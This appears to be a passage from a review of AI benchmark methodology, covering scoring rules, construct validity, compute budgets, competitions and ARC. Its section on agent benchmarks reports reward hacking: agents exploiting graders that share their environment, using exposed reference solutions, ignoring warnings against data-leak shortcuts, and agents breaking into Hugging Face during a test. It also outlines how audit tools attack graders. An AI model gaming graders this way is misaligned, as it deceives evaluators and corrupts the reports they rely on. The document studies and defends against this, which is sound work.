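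Pass-or-fail scoring also ignores any improvement beyond the pass mark. Dong and colleagues showed this with ALE-Bench, a collection of 40 programming contests in which each program receives a numerical score. They sorted the top ten models into tiers, starting a new tier whenever a model was significantly worse than the best model in the current tier. The table shows how many tiers each scoring rule produced from the same runs.

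| Scoring rule | Models released by end of 2025 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if as good as the median human | 1 | 1 |
| Pass if as good as the contest winner | 1 | 2 |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 2 | 1 |
| Graded credit beyond the median human | 2 | 3 |

Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated some of the later models, but 89% of the earlier ones then scored zero on every task. Graded scoring worked for both groups. For a quantity J, such as a program's speed, it is

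score = log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. If the reference solution is twice as fast as the baseline, a program four times as fast as the baseline scores 2 and one eight times as fast scores 3. The maximum prevents a single task from dominating the average.

Dong and colleagues then reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use a computer's command line. The original tests for these tasks measured a quantity, such as the time a database query took, but recorded only whether it met a threshold. Three of the four models tied on passes. On one task, every run by these three passed, but one model's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting point, and the other two models' were 1.3 times as fast.

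The evidence that graded scoring improves the overall ranking is weaker. In the rerun, graded scoring separated four of six pairs of models, compared with three for pass-or-fail scoring, and the result for the extra pair was borderline. On MLE-bench, which uses Kaggle contests, pass-or-fail scoring already distinguished the top models, and graded scoring produced one tier fewer. Many tasks also have no natural quantity to grade. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compared a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified.

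### Mastery or lost resolution

Top scores can converge because the models have mastered the task or because the benchmark no longer shows real differences between them. Akhtar and colleagues make this distinction and regard saturation through mastery as a sign of progress, but their index can't separate the two cases. On 2,500 items, scores of 0.12 and 0.10 give exactly the same index as 0.90 and 0.88, although models that fail about 90% of a test have clearly not mastered it.

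A leaderboard can't show why high-scoring models miss the remaining questions. Suppose five models all score 96%. The answer key might be wrong on the other 4% of questions, in which case the models may have mastered everything the test can measure, or those questions might be the only hard ones, and all five models might lack the same skill. To find out, someone has to give the models new and harder questions or examine the failures, as OpenAI did when it found that many of the unsolved tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty.

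On ALE-Bench, five models matched the median human on 39 of the 40 problems, but the contest scores from the same runs still separated the top ten models into three tiers. This is evidence that comparison with the median human was missing differences between the strongest models. Whether such differences matter depends on the use. If a database query only needs to finish within a second, three models that all achieve this are equally good. Someone who runs the query a million times a day would want to know which model wrote the fastest one.

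## Audits of agent benchmarks whose graders can be exploited

An agent on a coding benchmark can run commands, create files and sometimes use the internet, often on the same machine that later grades its work. It may therefore be able to raise its score without doing the task, by interfering with the grading or finding the answers. This is grader exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking. An image classifier cannot do this because it only returns a label and cannot affect the program that checks it.

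A score can rise in this way even if nobody has tuned the model to the test and no question has leaked into its training data. In Goodhart terms this is an adversarial failure, with the model as the adversary. Agents also sometimes leave the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

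### What a deliberate attacker can do

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack them. BenchJack works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches the code for flaws, and then builds a program to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

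BenchJack searches for eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues drew from past incidents. For example, the agent and the grader may share an environment, the agent may be able to access the answers, or the grader may rely on results that the agent could have altered. BenchJack found 219 flaws. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines very different tasks, its exploits still worked on many of them.

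The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how vulnerable it is. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can make the whole score meaningless.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure with weaker attackers. They told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, giving them the task descriptions but not the graders' code. The models found ways to pass 323 of the tasks (16%) without doing the work. They succeeded on 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas BenchJack could exploit nearly all of Terminal-Bench.

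Access to the code probably explains much of this difference, because an attacker that can read the code can look for one flaw that affects every task. Zhong and colleagues found that access helped on a task from KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics chips. Attackers that could read the grader found a particular exploit twice, while 49 attempts without access never found it. The figures "16% hackable" and "nearly 100% hackable" therefore depend on the attacker as well as the benchmark, and neither estimates how often an agent would exploit the grader if it were simply told to do the task.

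### Repairs

Wang and colleagues had another coding agent repair the flaws. After one round, the original attacks almost always failed. But when BenchJack tried new attacks on the repaired benchmarks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their basic design, in which the agent shares an environment with its grader, so blocking one route leaves others. They conclude that the lasting remedy is to separate the agent from the grader.

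The four benchmarks where repairs worked well had better isolation and stricter handling of the agent's output. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena, which tests web navigation, and OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. A share of zero means that BenchJack could find no further attacks, though a stronger attacker might.

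A repair can also make a grader reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues therefore used three agents: one attacks the grader, another repairs it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. They keep a repair only if the honest attempt still passes. They built the repairs with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested them against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the stronger model's attempts passed before and after the repairs.

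| Type of attempt | KernelBench (one task) | Terminal-Bench (77 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack based on a published exploit | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Attack without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Honest solution | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

KernelBench was easier to repair because its tasks share one grader, so a repair found on one task protects the rest. Terminal-Bench has more varied tasks, and the repairs there stopped only some of the attacks and rejected a larger number of honest solutions.

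Even the KernelBench grader needed a further repair. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had checked the earlier repairs against a fixed reference solution instead of a third agent. The final grader accepted the reference but rejected every honest attempt by two other models until the further repair relaxed two of its defences. Some tasks can't be fixed this way. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to delete a file by a secure method, but the result available to the grader is the same whether or not the agent used that method.

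### BaitBench

The attackers in these audits had instructions to find exploits. *BAITBENCH*, from August 2026, instead measures how often agents take a shortcut that they are free to ignore. Its three machine-learning tasks use synthetic tables of data. The agent repeatedly edits a prediction program to improve the program's score on a public test set, while the researchers keep a second test set hidden.

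In two of the tasks, the public test rows overlap with the training rows in a way that the hidden rows do not. An agent can learn a rule that works on all three sets, or exploit the overlap to get a better public score but a much worse hidden one. In the third task, the labels are random, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%, and the best an agent can do is report that there is nothing to learn.

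The researchers ran seven agents 180 times each, and two language models judged whether each submitted program relied on a shortcut. On average, the judges flagged 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

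The rates varied widely by task, from 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks with overlapping data to only 16.3% on the coin flips, so the average depends on the mix of tasks. Rates also fell as the tables grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data made the honest rule easier to learn.

Half of the runs included a warning against relying on leaked or duplicated data and similar shortcuts. The warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. In a separate test, asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

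The 54.0% rate with the warning is stronger evidence of misbehaviour than the 57.1% rate without it, because a warned agent that used the overlap was going against its instructions. Without the warning, the instructions told agents to get the best public score and forbade direct use of the test labels, but did not mention the overlap. A data scientist might reasonably use such a pattern if future data would contain it too. The judges were also told to count programs that came to rely on the shortcut through ordinary optimisation, so a run could count as reward hacking without any deliberate attempt to cheat.

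Many transcripts also suggest that the shortcut was deliberate. In runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time. The choice of judges seems to matter little, since a third model, unrelated to any of the agents, put the overall rate at 59.5%.

### Lower rates on other tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploits to be much rarer. It tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on practical jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The test environment had weaknesses typical of public benchmarks, with no extra ones added as bait. Thaman used fixed rules to find exploits in each run's records, whether or not the final answer was right. A manual check confirmed 47 of 50 flagged runs and found no missed exploits in 50 others.

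The exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining, had a rate of 0.6%. After pretraining, R1-Zero's training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on example answers. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

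All 13 models took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, which required more work but offered the same shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be significant by itself, and R1-Zero's reached 22.3%. Finding no shortcuts on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't take them on harder ones. Restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and checking outputs more strictly cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

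Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text games and had the software automatically record whenever a model used one. Twelve models used shortcuts in an average of 17.2% of trials, each a series of three games. How often a model did so could depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. GLM-5.1, for example, used one kind in 10% of trials and another in 60%. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced but did not eliminate them, and rates generally rose as the games became harder.

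These figures come from studies that used different tasks, models and counting rules, so they do not measure one underlying tendency to cheat. *BaitBench* told agents to keep improving a single number, and the shortcut was in the data they had to study anyway. Thaman's agents could usually finish the job honestly. *BaitBench* judged the final program, while Thaman counted exploits during the run. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, also counts attempts that the agent reversed or the system blocked.

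### How much of a published score is affected?

Finding out how many real benchmark passes depend on exploits requires reading the records of ordinary runs. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge the records of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a run as a violation only if its record showed a specific exploit, evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a connection between the exploit and the grade. The table gives their results for SWE-bench Pro, counting each task on which at least one of the model's passing attempts was a violation.

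| Model | Passed tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

The two newest models' rates fell mostly because they made less use of reference solutions that the benchmark had left exposed. Luo and colleagues do not credit this to better alignment, because access to those solutions may have differed between the test set-ups. Rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench, at 12.8% or less in the comparisons they report. It is also difficult to judge whether a run is legitimate. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 34, but agreement beyond chance was low (κ = 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

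Even an accurate violation rate doesn't show how much a score is inflated, because the model might have solved some of the exploited tasks without the exploits. Suppose a model passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks and half of those passes are violations. Its score without exploits could be anywhere from 40%, if it would have failed all the exploited tasks, to 80%, if it would have solved them all. Luo and colleagues' figures suggest that many exploited tasks are solvable. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had violations, and at least 20 of those passes had no confirmed violation. Fable 5 might also have solved some of them without exploits.

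Running the same model on a repaired benchmark gives a more direct estimate of how much exploits inflate scores. On *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), which blocks several ways of getting at the answers, one of the highest-ranked models scored 21.48 points lower than on the original. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a separate repair of the same benchmark, notes that the Verified version also revised 102 tasks, so blocking the exploits may not account for the whole drop. The drop was also measured for one model on one benchmark, so it can't be used to correct other published scores.

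Some developers and organisers now check runs themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developer found all four of the agent benchmarks it used vulnerable to some degree, repaired them before testing, and then found no significant reward hacking in its own runs. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a record of every passing run, and a language model inspects them all. A run that passes by using an exploit scores zero. If the submitter is at fault, the organisers remove the whole entry, as they did with a company that had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent.

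## What a test of open-ended competence must specify

A coding agent might score 70% on a benchmark with fresh questions, sound tests and a grader that nobody can exploit, and still be a poor choice for most programming jobs. The score measures its performance on those tasks, but people usually want to know about open-ended competence, the ability to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance. Whether the score is evidence of that ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

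### From a score to a claim

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* borrows an approach from educational testing, in which validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test. A researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. The table applies four of the paper's steps to the coding agent.

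| Step | Conclusion | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would solve about 70% of new tasks from the same source | The agent is independent of the test tasks, which are a large enough random sample |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other coding benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and scoring rules |
| Conceptualization | It is good at programming | The tasks and the scoring rule capture what programming involves |
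| Decision | A company should use it | The choice serves the company's goals, is fair to those affected and has no harmful side effects |

Drawing a conclusion from a low score also requires an argument. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that predicted how teenagers' lives would turn out, using a long-running survey of 4,242 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for a parent's layoff. These scores don't establish that life outcomes are unpredictable, because the survey had 12,942 variables, about three for each family, and later interviews found influences it had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* therefore concludes only that predictions from the data usually available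 are likely to be poor.

Few benchmark builders make such arguments in full. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the ability they were meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with evidence that they were valid, and 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

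One way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for is to see which other benchmarks rank models in the same order. Two tests of reasoning should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 models on 48 usable benchmarks and found that tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with one another. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared ability did.

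Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a common test of social bias, may be mislabeled, because it ranks models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

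The method can separate abilities that clearly differ. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the analysis needed separate traits to describe the two kinds of test. The result for reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor shared by most benchmark scores. Reasoning and knowledge may be distinct abilities that improve together as developers build larger models.

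### Two formal definitions of general competence

Another approach is to define general competence first and then ask how to test it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance in every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, and an environment whose program is 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth as much.

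Nobody can calculate this sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment. The weights are also partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all the lengths by no more than some fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which could easily reverse the order of two agents. The definition would also give an agent whose programmer had stored good strategies for the simplest environments the same score as one that worked them out.

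François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to correct for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which means how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, it is the average over a chosen set of tasks of

value × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

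Value is how much the tester cares about the task. The other three quantities measure information, relative to the information in a solution. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning.

Suppose two systems reach the required skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6 and a value of 1, so an ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second had the same experience but priors of 0.4, so its efficiency is 0.6/0.6, or 1.

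The quantities in Chollet's formula depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Estimating a language model's priors is especially hard when its developer has not disclosed the training data. Chollet's test, ARC, tries to control priors by using puzzles that require only basic notions such as objects, counting and shapes, with a few worked examples for each. The tester must also choose the tasks, their values and the skill level that counts as sufficient. The formula counts information but not computing power, so a system that tries a billion candidate solutions can look as efficient as one that tries three.

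### The population of tasks and the size of the sample

A practical test has to replace the infinite set of environments with a population that someone can sample. For example, it could replace "programming" with "bug reports filed this year in the 1,000 most-used Python projects". A tester can list those reports, draw some at random and estimate performance on all of them, with a margin of error.

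Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get. They cite a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers.

The number of tasks can also give a false impression of precision. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks in 20 families of ten, such as ten bugs from each of 20 projects. An agent that can handle one bug in a project can often handle the others, so the results within a family are correlated. With families of m tasks and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent tasks is effectively

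n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, this is 200/5.5, or about 36. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/36), or 8.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 76%. Treating all 200 tasks as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from about 53% to 67%.

| Design | Effective number of tasks | Standard error at 60% success |
|---|---|---|
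| 20 families of 10 | 36 | 8.1 points |
| 20 families of 20 | 38 | 7.9 points |
| 40 families of 10 | 73 | 5.7 points |
| 200 families of 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

Adding tasks to the existing families barely helps, even though it is usually the easiest way to make a benchmark bigger. Adding new families helps much more.

The standard error of 8.1 points is calculated by treating the 20 families as a random sample from a larger population. If the only question is performance on those 20 projects, the differences between them no longer add sampling error, and the standard error falls to about 2.4 points. The results can therefore be weak evidence about programming projects in general even though they are precise for these 20 familiar ones.

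### Novelty and learning during the test

A test of open-ended competence should include tasks that are new to the system. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, propose that no test task should be too similar to anything the system has encountered before, but they leave open how to measure similarity and how much is too much. A newly written school mathematics problem, for example, is still a familiar type of problem. The tester therefore has to say whether the novelty lies in the wording, the solution, the subject or the rules of the task, and how it was checked.

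Sculley and colleagues also treat a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. The rule is cautious, since a provider may promise not to store the questions, but it means that testers can't safely reuse a question after sending it to a model on its developer's servers.

The tester also has to decide what the system may learn during the test. Suppose two agents each solve seven tasks in a family of ten. The first keeps notes, fails the first three tasks and solves the rest. The second starts afresh each time and fails three tasks scattered through the series. Both score 70%, but only the first shows signs of having learned. If learning is part of the competence being tested, the test should report performance by position in the series and vary the task order. If not, the tester should wipe the agent's memory between tasks. The test should also specify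 whether the agent gets feedback and whether it may update its weights.

### The harness and the compute budget

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify the system under test, including the model's version, any fine-tuning, its settings and tools, and the inference budget, which limits how much computing it may do during the test. The same model can score differently with a different harness or budget.

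The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how an agent's budget affects its test results. Testers usually cap an agent's steps, tokens, time or spending, which AISI notes keeps tests affordable and comparable. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), researchers raised the token limit in stages on several benchmarks. Success on AISI's own cybersecurity tasks kept rising with the limit. Agents solved about 8% of these tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks required up to 50 million. On two public software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

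A low token cap does the most harm on long tasks. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the tasks that take a skilled person longer also required more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it was allowed at least 30 million tokens. The cap therefore also affects time horizons, which are estimates of the longest task an agent can finish, measured by how long the task would take a person.

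AISI concludes that a test should report a curve of performance against budget. Suppose model A scores 50% with 1 million tokens and 55% with 10 million, while model B scores 45% and 65%. Which model ranks first depends on the token cap. If a model's curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, its last score is only a lower bound on what it could score with a larger budget.

The curve does flatten on some tasks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. But agents can also exploit the graders in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, and a longer run gives them more time to find a way. Testers would have to inspect the successful runs to tell how much of the gain came from real solutions.

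AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, with no consistent trend in the gain per token. These results are compatible if newer models improve no faster per token than older ones but keep improving up to a larger budget.

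The rules for using the budget also matter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave agents 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, replaced earlier parts of a long run with summaries, and allowed up to 999 submissions. Allowing many submissions is reasonable for a programmer who can keep running the tests. But an agent that learns whether each answer is right can always solve a five-option multiple-choice question by the fifth try. A report of the curve must therefore state how many submissions the agent could make and what it learned after each one.

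### Human baselines and the scoring of failure

"Human level" depends on which humans took the test. On HANS, the test of sentence inference, a model with 85% accuracy would beat the crowd workers but not the linguists. A useful baseline comes with a description of who the people were, how much time and practice they had, what tools they used and whether good work earned them more. It also includes the people who gave up. If four people out of ten finish a task, averaging only their times makes the task look easier than it is. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison with people.

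The tester must also decide how to count repeated attempts. A 60% success rate could mean that an agent solves the same 60% of tasks every time, or that it has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| With five attempts per task | Always solves the same 60% | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 60% | 99% |
| Solved every time | 60% | 8% |

The second agent is better for finding a bug when someone can check its answers, while the first is better for unattended work, provided its owner knows which tasks it can do. An average success rate doesn't show this difference, so testers should run each task several times and report both figures.

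Whether a test should give partial credit also depends on its use. Graded scores work well for a program's speed, but an agent that moves 90% of a company's customer records to a new system and loses the rest may have done more harm than one that never started. Pass-or-fail scoring, however, gives zero both to an agent that stops and asks for help and to one that deletes the records. A test for real use should therefore record the damage from each failure as well as the number of failures.

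### Competitions with unseen data

Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle when they wrote their paper, argue that competitions are the best way to secure novelty. All the teams face a new task at the same time, so none can learn from an earlier round of published answers. The paper describes three designs:

- **Answers that do not exist yet.** In a 2023 contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that laboratories had not yet determined. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published results.
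- **Tasks written for the occasion.** Mathematicians wrote new olympiad-style problems for the AI Mathematical Olympiad.
- **Data collected after the deadline.** The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software issues that people had reported in the meantime.

The first and third designs protect strongly against memorised answers, because the answers or questions did not exist when the teams submitted, but they do not prevent every leak. In a Kaggle contest to find simulated alien signals among radio telescope data, the organisers had stored the simulated signals at a different numerical precision from the background. This caused tiny differences that were enough to reveal the signals.

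Competitions also do little to prevent test preparation, since a team that expects olympiad problems can practise on thousands of old ones. In Kaggle's most secure format, teams hand over their models to run offline, which developers of commercial models may refuse to do. A model released after the contest can't enter under the same conditions. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss of reproducibility and recommend analyses that combine the results of many contests. Kaggle, which Google owns, runs such contests and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that.

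### Hiding which tasks will count

Truong and colleagues address test preparation more directly by treating evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that are good at every task society needs but knows only some of those tasks, while the developer wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society.

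Suppose the evaluator instead scores the model on one task drawn at random from a hidden set. The developer's best strategy is then to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it seems. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4B × (distance between the developer's beliefs and society's needs)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. The distance is 0 if the developer expects each task exactly as often as society needs it, and 1 if the two do not overlap at all.

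This guarantee is informative only when the distance is below one quarter, because the loss can never exceed B anyway. It also depends on the developer mistakenly believing that the evaluator might test skills the evaluator has never thought of. A developer that correctly guessed which skills the evaluator had overlooked would ignore them, as it would ignore skills missing from a published list.

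Scoring on a single task is also very noisy. Using more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more of them each round. In the paper's model of this leakage, the bound is 4B × m/(m + N) after m of the N tasks have been revealed. With 400 tasks and ten revealed per round, the bound stops being informative after 13 rounds. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can limit the effects of leakage by continually finding gaps in its tests and adding tasks to fill them, for example from users' complaints.

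The simulation used 400 tasks based on a real exam benchmark and assumed that the evaluator knew only the tasks that left out four of eight underlying skills. Hidden tasks led to broader skills than a published list did, but the simulated developers followed the incentives in the model, and nobody has yet shown that real companies do the same. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks. An evaluator could publish each task after using it, though that would speed up the leakage.

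### Can a fixed sample certify anything?

Some sceptics think better test design cannot solve the problem. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a low error on it can't guarantee good performance once the distribution changes. They think human life changes in ways that no past data can capture. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, make the milder argument that future tasks may differ in kind from today's, so nobody can list them all and every test leaves out something that may later matter.

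This is logically correct, because two systems can give the same answers on every test item and different answers on everything else. The networks that differed only in their random seeds came close to doing this, with ordinary images as the test items and pixelated images as the other cases.

But the argument applies equally to driving tests, medical exams and drug trials, none of which can guarantee performance when conditions change. People rely on them because past results have predicted later ones well enough. How well a benchmark does this has to be measured, and it varies. Ordinary accuracy closely predicted performance on several new collections of photographs, but was almost useless for predicting performance on tissue images from a new hospital.

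Landgrebe and Smith also predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. But the leading models of 2024 did about as well on the newly written problems of GSM1k as on the old ones. They also cite scores of roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro as a sign of how models perform when they can't rely on leaked answers. The best score was above 80% by the time of their paper, so the 23% was out of date, even though faulty tasks and exploits inflate the newer figure. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a flawed benchmark does not show that an ability is absent.

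A test can support a claim about a kind of change only if the tester has sampled changes of that kind. Suppose a cancer detector works at all of 20 hospitals drawn at random from one country. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that it would fail at no more than about 14% of that country's hospitals. Testing thousands more slides from the same 20 hospitals would hardly improve this figure, while testing at 60 hospitals without a failure would lower it to about 5%. Neither result would cover a new type of scanner that all the hospitals began using the following year, so someone would have to test the detector again.

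## Experiments in unfamiliar interactive environments

In an interactive environment, a system has to act to learn about its situation, and each action changes what it sees next, whereas an exam question gives it all the information it needs at once. Researchers usually use games for these tests because they can run them with few resources and make new ones.

### Levels kept out of training

Reinforcement learning researchers long trained and tested their agents on the same games, without a separate test set. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well agents did on levels they hadn't trained on. Their platform game, CoinRun, can generate practically endless levels, so they trained agents on one set and tested them on another. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new ones, and some gap remained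 even with 16,000. In 2019, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced the Procgen benchmark, which extended the method to 16 games. In some of them, agents needed about 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on old ones.

Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator reveals memorisation but not every shortcut. CoinRun always placed its coin at the far end of the level. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents often ran past it to the end. They had learned to go right, which ordinary CoinRun levels could not have shown because going right always led to the coin.

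DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the game as well as the level. Its software generated three-dimensional worlds and simple goals within them, such as standing near a purple sphere. After training on about 700,000 different games, the agents made some progress on nearly all of the held-out games that a person could play. But XLand gave each agent a description of its goal, and the training games had the same objects and controls as the held-out ones.

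### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC, Chollet's test of skill-acquisition efficiency, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its static puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles. According to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reposted, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024 within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

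ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. By November 2026, the leading commercial models scored above 90%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests and an annual contest, believes test preparation contributed to this rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third version, explains how this could work. The private puzzles resembled the public ones, and a computer can check the answers. A developer who had never seen a private puzzle could therefore have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.

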